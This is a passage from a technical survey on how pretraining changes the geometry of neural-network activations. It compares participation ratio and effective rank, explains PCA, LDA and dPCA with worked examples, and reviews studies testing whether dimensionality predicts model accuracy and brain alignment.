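With random weights, this count stayed the same from the first layer to the last on all four datasets. It also stayed the same with a pretrained input stage followed by 24 random layers. With pretrained weights, the count first rose by a factor of 2.9 to 7.5 and then fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.3, so the last layer's count was 1.4 to 2.3 times the first layer's. The effect of pretraining would therefore look two to three times as large at the peak as at the last layer.

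The rise is not a general property of trained transformers. Gong and colleagues also trained a transformer on individual datasets in the usual supervised way, and its count rose by a factor of only 1.11 on average and then fell by a factor of 2.33.

The late fall in TabPFN-3 looks like partial class collapse. Across 105 datasets with more than two classes, those with a larger fall in the last layers also had a larger increase in class separation. This correlation doesn't show that the compression caused the separation.

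### The phases of language-model pretraining

A comparison also depends on when pretraining stops. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the geometry of two language model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, at many points during training, using the last token of each text. The paper calls its main measure RankMe, but the formula uses the variances, so in this report's terms it is the effective rank.

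While the training loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

- During warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing, it fell rapidly. The models' outputs at this stage were repetitive and took little account of the context.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, it grew by a factor of two to three.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again as the variance became more concentrated along the strongest directions.

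The phases appeared in models of different sizes and in both intermediate and final layers. The largest OLMo-2 model that Li and colleagues followed, with 7 billion parameters, seemed to begin further rounds of expansion and compression late in training. Language models often develop very large activations at the first token, but these probably don't explain the pattern, because Li and colleagues used only last tokens.

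To look for a cause, they analysed a much simpler model. In that model, the phases can arise from ordinary next-token training if some tokens are far more common than others and the layer has far fewer units than the vocabulary has tokens. Real language models meet both conditions.

Li and colleagues also link the phases to what the models learn. They compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during compression. However, many things change during training, so the shared timing is weak evidence that the change in geometry caused the change in ability.

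The network that Roger and colleagues trained from scratch also seems to have gone through the first phase. Its effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. The copy that started from language weights skipped this collapse. A pretrained model could therefore show a much larger drop relative to a random network just after warm-up than a little later, even though the random network is the same in both comparisons.

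Li and colleagues found that, after pretraining, effective rank rises when a model learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). It falls under reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Comparing a released chat model with random weights therefore combines the effects of all these stages, and some of those effects may cancel out.

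### Which directions fine-tuning keeps

A change in PR does not show whether training kept the old directions or replaced them. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for fine-tuning.

Their theory uses a very simple network, in which each input coordinate has one hidden weight and one output weight. The product of the two is the coefficient β with which that coordinate affects the output. When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the smallest total penalty. The form of the penalty depends on the size of the initial weights, and it has three limiting cases:

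| Penalty on each coordinate | Preferred solution |
|---|---|
| $\lvert\beta\rvert$ | Few coordinates, whether or not pretraining used them |
| $\beta^2/\lvert\beta_{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Coordinates that pretraining used, with no preference for few |
| $\beta^2$ | Many coordinates with small coefficients, whatever pretraining used |

Here β_pre is the coefficient after pretraining. In the second case, a coordinate that pretraining relied on heavily is cheap to use again.

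Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot both fully reuse its pretrained features and fully select among them, though doing both would be ideal. The exponents of β and β_pre in the penalty always add up to between 1 and 2, and the three cases give 1 + 0, 2 − 1 and 2 + 0. A penalty of |β|/|β_pre| would combine full selection with full reuse, but its exponents add up to 0. With intermediate initial weights, the network does both partially, keeping some pretrained features and dropping others.

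If this intermediate case holds, fine-tuning should lower PR, and nearly all the remaining directions should already have been there after pretraining. Testing the second prediction requires a count of the directions shared by the network before and after fine-tuning. A simple count is CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two PRs. Suppose a network has 36 equally strong directions before fine-tuning and keeps nine of them, equally strong, afterwards. CKA is 9/√(36 × 9) = 0.5, the geometric mean of the PRs is 18, and their product is 9. If the nine directions were all new, CKA and the product would be 0.

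Anguita and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 with a measure called the effective number of shared dimensions. They pretrained the network on 98 of CIFAR-100's 100 image classes and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random splits. When they reduced the scale of the initial weights in the ways the theory suggests, fine-tuning lowered the PR of the last layer, and the effective number of shared dimensions stayed close to the new PR.

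The fall in PR is weak support for the theory, because full class collapse with two classes would give a PR of 1 whether or not the theory is correct. The shared dimensions are better evidence, because a network could separate two classes along new directions instead. But the theory covers only a small linear network, and the experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared. They also compared the network before and after fine-tuning, without a random control. Measuring the dimensions a pretrained network shares with its own random initialisation would show how much of the initial geometry survives pretraining.

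### What a gap in PR shows by itself

Opposite changes during pretraining can produce the same gap in PR between a pretrained network and a random one. Suppose a random network has a variance of 30 along one direction and 1 along each of 20 others, which gives a PR of 2.7. If pretraining shrinks the largest variance to 1, PR rises to 21. If it raises each of the 20 smaller variances to 30, PR also rises to 21. The first change suppresses a difference between inputs that the random network passed on strongly, while the second amplifies 20 differences that it passed on weakly.

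The total variance separates the two cases, because it falls from 50 to 21 in the first and rises to 630 in the second. Papers that report PR could easily report it too. Kutluozen and colleagues tested encoders on cartoon scenes and found that the features of pretrained encoders had 14 to 29 times the total variance of those of random ones, a difference that PR does not measure. Total variance is less useful after a normalisation step, because that step sets the scale of the activations.

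If the inputs, layer and preprocessing match, and the gap in PR between the pretrained and random networks is larger than the variation between random seeds, then the learned weights changed the geometry of the activations on those inputs. The gap establishes nothing more specific, whichever network has the higher PR.

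## What PCA, LDA and dPCA each show

A difference in participation ratio (PR) between a pretrained and a random network does not show which directions changed, or whether they relate to a property such as the language of a text. To find out, researchers often project the activations onto a few directions and plot the result. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses these directions without labels. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses one set of labels, and demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) can use several, such as language and topic. The three methods can produce very different plots of the same activations.

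A layer with two units is enough to show this. Suppose half of the inputs belong to each of two classes. Within each class, the activations are normally distributed, with a variance of 100 along x and 1 along y. The classes have the same mean on x, but their means on y are 1.5 and −1.5. The activations therefore form two long, thin ellipses, one just above the other.

### PCA

PCA needs only the centred activations. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, write the method as the problem of minimising

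$$\lVert X-D^{\top}DX\rVert^2$$

Here X has one column per input, D projects each input onto the chosen directions, and D^⊤ turns the result back into activations. Minimising this error is the same as maximising the variance along the chosen directions, because a point's squared distance from the centre is fixed and, by Pythagoras' theorem, equals its squared distance along those directions plus the squared error.

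In the example, the variance along y is 3.25, of which 1 comes from the spread within the classes and 1.5² = 2.25 from the distance between them. The first principal component (PC1) is x, which has 100/103.25 = 96.9% of the total variance, and PR is 1.06. Since the classes have the same mean on x, predicting the class from PC1 is no better than guessing.

PC1 would separate the classes only if they were much further apart. The variance along y exceeds 100 only if the means lie beyond ±9.95, almost ten within-class standard deviations from the midpoint. Classes that overlap completely in a PCA plot can therefore still be easy to tell apart.

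PCA also requires its components to be at right angles, but a network's features need not be. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and their directions are 60° apart. PC1 then lies halfway between them and captures 75% of the variance, PC2 is at right angles to PC1, and neither matches a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the right-angle requirement among PCA's limitations. It also reports that, in a recent benchmark, PCA did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts in activations and at steering models by changing those activations.

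### LDA

LDA needs a class label for every input. It looks for the direction w that maximises the variance between classes relative to the variance within them:

$$J(w)=\frac{w^{\top}S_B\,w}{w^{\top}S_W\,w}$$

S_B is the covariance of the class means, and S_W is the covariance of the inputs around their own class mean. In the example, the ratio is 0/100 = 0 along x and 2.25/1 = 2.25 along y, so the LDA direction is y. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the means is wrong only when an input lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from its own class mean, toward the other mean. It is therefore right about 93% of the time, although the difference between the class means makes up only 2.2% of the total variance.

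For two classes with means m₁ and m₂, the solution is

$$w=S_W^{-1}(m_1-m_2)$$

With K classes, LDA returns up to K − 1 axes, which are the leading eigenvectors of S_W⁻¹S_B.

Multiplying by S_W⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions. Suppose the class means move to (3, 1.5) and (−3, −1.5), so that the classes differ more along x than along y. Projecting the inputs onto the line between the means classifies only 65% correctly, because most of the spread along that line comes from the noise on x. The LDA axis, (0.02, 1), is almost exactly y and classifies 94% correctly.

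### dPCA

Neuroscientists developed dPCA because a single neuron often responds to several things at once, such as a stimulus and the animal's decision. The same problem arises in artificial networks. dPCA needs each input to be labelled with the value of every variable, and it needs at least one input for every combination of values.

Suppose a researcher gives a language model English and French texts about food and sport. One unit has these average activations:

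| | Food | Sport | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| French | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. English adds 2 and French subtracts 2, while food adds 1 and sport subtracts 1. Adding these effects gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 for English texts about food, but the actual average is 9. The remaining 1 is the interaction, meaning the part of the response that depends on the combination of language and topic. It is +1 or −1 in every cell of the table. The variances are 4 for language, 1 for topic and 1 for the interaction, which add up to 6, the variance of the four averages.

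Doing this for every unit gives one matrix X_φ for each part φ, in which each input's activations are replaced by the value of that part for its condition. The differences between texts in the same condition count as noise. For each part, dPCA then minimises

$$\lVert X_\varphi-F_\varphi D_\varphi X\rVert^2$$

The decoder D_φ reads a few numbers from the full activations, and the encoder F_φ turns those numbers into an estimate of X_φ. For the language part, for instance, the estimate should be the same for texts about food and sport, so variation due to topic increases the error. Kobak and colleagues solve the problem in three steps:

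1. Find the matrix A that best predicts X_φ from X by linear regression, which is $A=X_\varphi X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$.
2. Apply PCA to the predictions AX, and use the leading directions as the columns of F_φ.
3. Set D_φ to $F_\varphi^{\top}A$.

In the original two-class example, with class as the only variable, A multiplies x by 0 and y by 2.25/3.25 = 0.69. The encoder and decoder both point along y, so dPCA also classifies 93% correctly.

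The encoder and decoder can also differ, unlike in PCA. With the class means at (3, 1.5) and (−3, −1.5), the encoder points along the line between the means, the direction in which the classes differ. The decoder points almost exactly along y, because the classes are easiest to tell apart on that axis.

### Regularisation and balance

With 500 inputs and 768 units, XX^⊤ has no inverse, so the regression step fails. Kobak and colleagues add a penalty, μ‖FD‖², which replaces XX^⊤ with the invertible matrix XX^⊤ + μI. They choose μ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest.

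The penalty shrinks the estimate most along low-variance directions. A penalty of 10 per input shrinks it by only 9% along a direction with a variance of 100, but by 75% along one with a variance of 3.25. Kobak and colleagues set μ in proportion to the total squared activation, which makes penalties comparable between datasets. This scaling also matters when comparing pretrained and random networks, because their total variances can differ by a factor of more than ten, and a fixed penalty would suppress far more of the network with the smaller activations.

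The split into parts also assumes a balanced design, with the same number of inputs in each condition. Suppose the researcher has 100 English texts about food and 100 French texts about sport, but only ten English texts about sport and ten French texts about food. Averaging over all texts in each language gives 8.6 for English and 3 for French. The apparent effect of language rises from 4 to 5.6 because most of the English texts are about food.

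Giving each condition's average the same weight solves this problem only if every combination occurs. In one experiment that Kobak and colleagues analysed, rats made essentially no mistakes on pure odours. The combination of a pure odour and a wrong choice was therefore missing, and the researchers had to leave those odours out of the fit. Standard dPCA also can't handle a continuous variable, such as text length, unless the researcher divides it into groups or adds a model of how activations depend on it.

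### How the methods rank directions

PCA, LDA and dPCA would disagree about which direction matters most even if each had perfect data. Suppose the directions are uncorrelated, and one of them has variance a between classes and variance w within them. PCA ranks it by a + w and LDA by a/w. dPCA ranks it by a²/(a + w), which is how much of the variance between the class means the decoder can recover. The table gives these scores for the two-class example and for four classes with means at (±10, ±1):

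| Direction | Between (a) | Within (w) | PCA | LDA | dPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, x | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classes, y | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Four classes, x | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 50 |
| Four classes, y | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

With four classes, LDA ranks y first because the class means lie ten standard deviations from the midpoint along y. Along x they lie only one standard deviation from it, so the classes overlap. dPCA still ranks x first because the class means are furthest apart along x. LDA is therefore better for telling the classes apart, while dPCA better preserves the distances between their means.

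If there are only two classes, LDA and dPCA always choose the same axis, because the class means differ along just one line. Kobak and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar components in all their datasets, and they suggest this was partly because every decision had only two options.

### dPCA on brain recordings

Kobak and colleagues tested dPCA on four sets of recordings, two from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and two from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats:

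| Animals | Neurons | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 832 | Compare two vibrations felt three seconds apart |
| Monkeys | 956 | Judge whether two squares appeared in the same place |
| Rats | 437 | Choose a water port according to an odour |
| Rats | 214 | Choose a water port according to a mixture of odours |

The largest fraction of a component's variance that comes from a single part of the activity measures how well the component isolates that part. In the vibration task, this fraction averaged 0.55 for individual neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 dPCA components. The dPCA components separated the variables while explaining almost as much variance as the principal components.

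In all four datasets, 65% to 90% of the variance that remained after allowing for noise came from changes over the course of a trial that were the same in every condition, and so were unrelated to the variables the experimenters had manipulated. An analysis based only on the largest components would mostly have described this common time course.

For the square task, there were also recordings from the same area before the monkeys were trained, when they saw the same squares but made no decision. dPCA found similar leading components for the stimulus and the interaction before and after training, but the components for the decision and for memory appeared only after training. However, the untrained monkeys already had a functioning visual system, so they were much more like a pretrained network before fine-tuning than a randomly initialised one.

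An interaction component can reflect a simple variable rather than a complicated response. In the first odour task, the interaction between odour and decision indicated whether the rat had chosen correctly and would get a reward. In the square task, the interaction component indicated the position of the second square, which followed from the position of the first and whether the two matched.

### Factors that a PCA plot misses

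*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives an example from language models. A linear probe on the activations could distinguish information a model had learned in an earlier stage of fine-tuning from information it had learned in a later one. But the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two principal components, which accounted for less than 7% and 6% of the variance, respectively.

In other cases the plot works well. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that PC1 captured most of the difference in mean activation between questions that require reasoning and questions that require recall. Datasets of these two kinds may also differ in many other ways, including question length and subject, which would help make the difference large.

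This limitation can produce a false result when a pretrained network is compared with a random one. Suppose the two-class cloud comes from a random network, and pretraining reduces the variance along x from 100 to 1 without changing y. PC1 switches from x to y, and PR rises from 1.06 to 1.6. A PCA plot would now show two classes instead of one long cloud, as if pretraining had created the distinction, even though LDA would classify 93% of inputs correctly in both networks.

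Wheeler and colleagues trained two networks, a ResNet and a PointNet, on particle-track recordings from one detector and tested them on three types of particle event from another. In PCA plots, the ResNet's points formed several narrow, separate structures before training and a more diffuse cloud afterwards. The shape of the PointNet's points also changed. But a linear probe's accuracy rose only from 85% to 88% for the ResNet and stayed at about 99% for the PointNet. Wheeler and colleagues therefore treat the plots as descriptions of geometry, not measures of classification performance.

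*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) keeps 150 components, rather than only the first few, and chooses the one that best separates two languages, measured by the difference between their means in standard deviations. In the two-class example, this would select y, where the difference is 3, over x, where it is 0. Choosing the best of 150 components requires a check on new data, because with 100 sentences per language and meaningless labels, the largest difference would typically be about 0.4 by chance.

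Another option is to average the activations within each condition before applying PCA. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) does this for a language model playing a repeated game with four choices, so that differences between individual games don't obscure the changes from round to round. Each PCA then uses 64 averages, one for each choice in each of the 16 rounds. In the two-class example, averaging would leave two points, and PC1 would be close to y and explain 100% of the variance. The resulting variance shares describe how the averages differ, so they are not comparable with shares computed from individual inputs.

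### Perfect separation of meaningless labels

LDA has the opposite weakness, because with enough units it finds a separation whether or not one exists. Suppose a layer has 768 units and a researcher flips a coin to label each of 500 inputs. A direction w and a constant b separate the labels perfectly if

$$w\cdot x_i+b=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{for heads}\\ -1 & \text{for tails}\end{cases}$$

for every input x_i. This is a set of 500 equations with 769 unknowns, 768 for w and one for b. Unless the activations are aligned in some special way, the equations have a solution for any labels. All the heads then project to one point and all the tails to another, so the variance within the classes is zero and LDA's ratio is infinite.

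This can still happen when there are more inputs than units. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a flat boundary can separate half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) points in d dimensions, provided the points have no special alignment. With 768 units, that is 1,538 inputs.

A plot of the training data would therefore show two perfectly separated groups for a pretrained network, a random network and a table of random numbers. On new inputs with coin-flip labels, accuracy would be about 50% in all three cases. The test set also needs to be large enough, since accuracy on 100 new inputs would be 60% or more about 3% of the time by chance.

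### What dPCA's variance shares depend on

The share of variance that dPCA assigns to a variable depends partly on which values the researcher chose. In the earlier table, language accounted for 67% of the variance between the averages, while topic and the interaction accounted for 17% each. If the researcher replaced French with a language that doubled the unit's language effect and left everything else unchanged, language's share would rise to 89% and topic's would fall to 6%, even though the unit's response to topic had not changed. A low share for topic therefore does not mean that the network responds weakly to topics in general.

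Noise also affects the shares unevenly. Averaging over a limited number of texts leaves some noise in each average, and Kobak and colleagues show that the noise in each part is proportional to its degrees of freedom, the number of values in it that can vary independently. With ten languages and ten topics, there are 9 degrees of freedom for language, 9 for topic and 81 for the interaction, so the interaction would account for about 82% of the variance between the averages even if neither variable had any effect. Kobak and colleagues estimate the noise in each part and subtract it before reporting the shares.

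A variable's share of the variance can also include the effects of anything that changes along with its label. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) applied dPCA to recordings from two monkeys that each performed three tasks. One component separated the memory task from the two attention tasks, and another separated the attention tasks from each other. The monkeys always did the memory task last, because they refused to return to the attention tasks after it. Tiredness or drift in the recordings could therefore have contributed to the component that separated the memory task. Mouille and colleagues corrected each trial for the activity shortly before its cue appeared, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

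The equivalent risk in a language model is that the labels correlate with simple properties of the text. English and Japanese sentences use different tokens, so dPCA would find a language component even in a model with random weights.

### Axes fitted to one model

Some studies fit PCA to one model and project another model's activations onto the same axes. PCA chooses the leading components to capture as much of the first model's variance as that number of directions can, but a different set of the same size may capture more of the second model's variance.

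The two-class example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a second model produces the same cloud rotated by 90°, so that its classes differ along x. The two models have the same spectrum, PR and LDA accuracy, but the first model's PC1 captures 96.9% of the first model's variance and only 3.1% of the second's. In a plot along this axis, the second model's activations would appear to have collapsed, and the classes would be clearly separated in the second model but not in the first. Fitting the axes to the second model instead would reverse both conclusions.

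Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, compare ways of training a small language model to combine facts it has memorised with facts in the prompt. For each pair of models, they fitted two principal components to one model's activations, projected the other model's activations onto them and plotted how the average activation had moved for each type of question. The averages moved in distinct directions when training had started with the two skills separately, but stayed close together when it had started with combined questions. Cheng and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disentangled skills and the second as entangled skills.

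The plots are weak evidence for that interpretation. They show only changes along the first model's two main directions, and a shift in the average does not show how much the groups overlap. The combined training could have separated the skills along a direction with little variance, as in the two-class example. Testing a probe on held-out questions in each model would measure that separation directly.

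Shared axes make even less sense for comparing a pretrained network with a random one than for comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Fine-tuning starts from the earlier model's weights, so the units may still have similar roles, but unit 17 of a pretrained network has no particular relation to unit 17 of a random one. It is better to fit each network separately and compare quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes, such as variance shares and held-out accuracy.

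Shared axes can work when the models' outputs have the same meaning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalM*, compared two models that forecast the activity of neurons in mice. They fitted PCA to the real recordings and projected both sets of forecasts onto the resulting axes, so neither model gained an advantage from the choice of axes. CalM's forecasts followed the main patterns in the real activity more closely than its competitor's.

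### LDA and dPCA on learned embeddings

Xu and colleagues also applied LDA to CalM's neuron embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model learns for each neuron. The mice saw a black or white cue and then turned left or right in a maze. Xu and colleagues divided the neurons into four groups by which cue and which turn they responded to more strongly. In the plane that LDA found, the strength of the neurons' response to the cue changed gradually along one direction, and the strength of their response to the turn changed along a roughly perpendicular one.

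LDA does not force either pattern to appear, but the researchers chose the two directions for their correlation with the responses, so some correlation would appear even by chance. They therefore compared the result with shuffled data, where the correlations were significantly lower. The pattern also appeared in two mice whose recordings they had not used to train the main model.

dPCA has been less common on language-model embeddings. Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, asked 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella and to describe a typical daily routine. They divided each account into short statements and used an OpenAI model to turn every statement into a vector of 1,536 numbers. With dPCA, they then looked for directions that changed from the beginning to the end of an account in the same way for both topics.

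On 10,000 stories that were written by language models and not used for fitting, the leading time component predicted whether a passage came from the start or the end of a story with 62.9% accuracy, significantly better than random directions. A component that distinguished the two topics reached only 53.8%, which was not significantly better.

This is a demanding test because the component had to work on different stories by different writers. But an accuracy of 63% shows that it captures only a modest part of what distinguishes beginnings from endings. The result does not show whether the embedding model learned this direction or whether simpler properties, such as the words people use to open a story, could explain the accuracy. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't run the same analysis on a randomly initialised copy.

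### Held-out data, shuffled labels and random weights

Any step that uses labels, including choosing components and setting the size of a penalty, must not use held-out data. If each row of the activation matrix is a token, whole texts should be held out. Splitting a text would put its tokens in both the training and the test data, and a classifier could then succeed by using features specific to that text.

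Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels shows how accurate it would be by chance. Kobak and colleagues held out one trial per condition for each neuron, fitted dPCA to the rest and used its decoders to classify the held-out trials. They averaged the accuracy over 100 such splits, then repeated the procedure for 100 shuffles of the labels. They counted a result as significant only if its accuracy exceeded that of all 100 shuffles at ten or more consecutive time points. Requiring consecutive points matters because, with hundreds of time points, a few would exceed every shuffle by chance.

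Scoring better on real labels than on shuffled ones shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that training put it there. Testing that requires running the same analysis on a network with random weights. On a task with three types of particle event, Wheeler and colleagues found that always guessing the most common type was right 54% of the time. A linear probe reached 91% on a random ResNet and 98% on one trained to distinguish two types of particle from the same experiment. The probe would easily beat shuffled labels on both networks, yet training accounts for only 7 of the 44 percentage points above guessing.

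## Whether dimensionality predicts performance

A linear probe needs labelled data for every task. Participation ratio (PR), RankMe and intrinsic dimension need only a network's activations, so it would be useful if they predicted performance. Researchers could use them to detect when activations have collapsed into a few directions, to choose between similar trained models, or to tell a trained network from an untrained one. A measure can work for one of these purposes and fail for the others. Most of the evidence concerns choosing between trained models.

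### Why more dimensions could help or hurt

The usual argument for more dimensions comes from Cover's theorem on flat boundaries. If 20 points with no special alignment are each given one of two labels, a flat boundary can separate the two classes for about 1% of all possible labellings in four dimensions, 50% in nine and 99% in 14. Activations with more dimensions could therefore suit more tasks. However, every direction with any variance counts as a dimension in the theorem, so it concerns rank rather than PR. It also applies only to the training data.

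The argument for fewer dimensions is that a classifier has less to ignore once training has removed nuisance variation, such as differences in lighting.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose the means of two classes are a distance of 1 apart, and the activations in each class also vary around their mean along D other directions, with a total variance of V. A classifier stores one example of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer example. On average, the squared distance to the wrong example is larger by 1, and this difference has a standard deviation of V√(12/D). Accuracy therefore depends on both V and D:

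| Directions (D) | Variance along each | Total variance (V) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 83% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 1 | 97% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 68% |

The PR within each class can rise from 10 to 40 whether a classifier gets better or worse. The classifier improves when the same variance spreads over 40 directions instead of 10, because chance differences between examples average out. It gets worse when the rise comes from adding 30 directions of nuisance variation.

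### Predicting activity in visual cortex

An early study by Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, posted in 2022 and published in 2024, found that image networks with higher effective dimensionality, measured with PR, were better at predicting activity in visual cortex and at learning new categories. According to *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), a 2023 study found a similar but weaker correlation between dimensionality and brain prediction in audio models.

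Later work makes the link with visual cortex look less general. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, used 516 layers from 32 image networks to predict recordings from four visual areas. PR was not well correlated with the prediction error. Their theory explains why, by writing the error as a sum over principal components:

$$E=\sum_i W_i E_i$$

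W_i is the share of variance in the brain responses that lies along component i, and E_i measures how poorly the regression learns that component from the available data. The eigenvalues determine E_i but not W_i, so two networks with the same PR can predict brain responses with very different accuracy.

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, reduced each trained network to the five or ten dimensions it shared most with other networks, then tested whether the network and the human brain represented the same pairs of images as similar. The agreement was slightly higher than with all the dimensions, so a network can resemble the brain on a common measure with very few dimensions. This does not directly contradict the earlier study, because this kind of measure mostly reflects high-variance directions, whereas regression can also use low-variance ones.

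Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that vision models with a lower intrinsic dimension predicted human brain activity better and were more accurate on ImageNet. They estimated dimension from each point's nearest neighbours, and the correlations were weaker with larger neighbourhoods. They conclude that local rather than global dimension matters, but their global estimate uses the same method with more neighbours, so it does not test PR. Activations can have a high PR and a low intrinsic dimension at once, as the example of narrowly tuned neurons showed.

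"Local" is also a loose description of the brain result. When Yu and colleagues combined several architectures, they used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in their earlier analysis, which were 50 images for accuracy and 1,000 for brain prediction.

### A test on 260 vision models

Arputharaj and colleagues compared label-free measures with the accuracy of 260 pretrained vision models on six main datasets. They measured accuracy with two probes of the final layer's activations. The linear probe was a regularised least-squares fit, and the nearest-neighbour probe gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar activations.

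Arputharaj and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Many of the models are closely related, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, so they grouped models by architecture, width and training objective, and resampled whole groups 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. They also corrected for the number of tests.

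| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, linear | Intrinsic dimension, neighbour | RankMe, linear | RankMe, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.69 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

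Lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets and with both probes. Every correlation in the table is significant except the 0.09 for RankMe on Flowers-102. However, a correlation of −0.18 is too weak to be very useful, since it explains only about 3% of the variation in the models' accuracy ranks. The ImageNet results are less trustworthy because most of the models were trained on ImageNet.

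Model size could explain part of the pattern, since Yu and colleagues found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension. When Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation with linear-probe accuracy stayed significant on five datasets, including Flowers-102 (−0.66) and CIFAR-100 (−0.43), but disappeared on Places-365.

Their list includes Self-Cluster, a close relative of PR, but not PR itself. Self-Cluster is the reciprocal of the uncentred PR of activation vectors scaled to length 1. It is rescaled to be 0 when the vectors point evenly in all directions and 1 when they all lie along one line. A high Self-Cluster therefore means a low uncentred PR. The correlation between Self-Cluster and accuracy was between −0.30 and 0.09 for the linear probe, and between −0.60 and −0.36 for the nearest-neighbour probe. So a higher uncentred PR went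 with better nearest-neighbour classification, but it was a poor predictor of linear-probe accuracy.

### Architecture, width and training objective

The results change when the models are split into groups. The next table gives the range of linear-probe correlations over the six datasets, with the number of significant ones in brackets:

| Models | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
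| ConvNeXt (52) | −0.95 to −0.05 (5) | 0.36 to 0.82 (6) | −0.64 to 0.80 (3) |
| RegNet (63) | −0.64 to −0.25 (4) | 0.70 to 0.94 (6) | −0.16 to 0.60 (5) |
| ResNet (64) | −0.62 to 0.28 (2) | 0.55 to 0.84 (6) | 0.21 to 0.62 (4) |
| Vision transformer (55) | −0.91 to −0.06 (5) | 0.18 to 0.65 (5) | −0.05 to 0.61 (4) |
| Self-supervised (32) | −0.88 to 0.28 (5) | −0.18 to 0.62 (2) | 0.37 to 0.89 (6) |
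| Supervised (209) | −0.66 to −0.11 (3) | 0.18 to 0.52 (5) | −0.28 to 0.36 (3) |

Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is the most reliable measure overall, which is fair for a mixed collection of models. But within a single architecture, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was significant in 23 of 24 cases, and intrinsic dimension's in only 16. Architectures probably differ in their typical RankMe for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which would weaken the correlation when architectures are mixed. A mixed collection is also a harder test than Garrido and colleagues intended for RankMe.

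Width may explain much of RankMe's success within architectures. RankMe can't exceed the number of units, and wider models in a family are often larger and more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by width, the correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 cases and significantly negative in eight. Division may overcorrect, because RankMe need not grow in proportion to width, so comparing models of equal width would be a cleaner test.

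How well dimensionality predicts performance also depends on the training objective. For self-supervised models, which learn without labels, stable rank predicted accuracy on all six datasets. For supervised models, the correlation was positive on Food-101 and Flowers-102 but negative on EuroSAT. Self-Cluster had correlations with accuracy of −0.63 to −0.91 on five datasets for self-supervised models, but no significant correlation on any dataset for supervised ones. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ because many self-supervised objectives explicitly reward spreading the activations out, while ordinary classification training does not. The exact correlations for self-supervised models are uncertain because only 32 were tested.

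### Correlations that depend on the method

The condition number is the largest singular value of the activation matrix divided by the smallest nonzero one, so it is high when some directions are very weak. With the linear probe, a higher condition number went with higher accuracy on four of the six datasets, and the correlation reached 0.55 on EuroSAT. With the nearest-neighbour probe, only the correlations on EuroSAT (0.33) and Flowers-102 (0.19) were significant.

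Much of this apparent success came from the way the linear probe calculates its weights:

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

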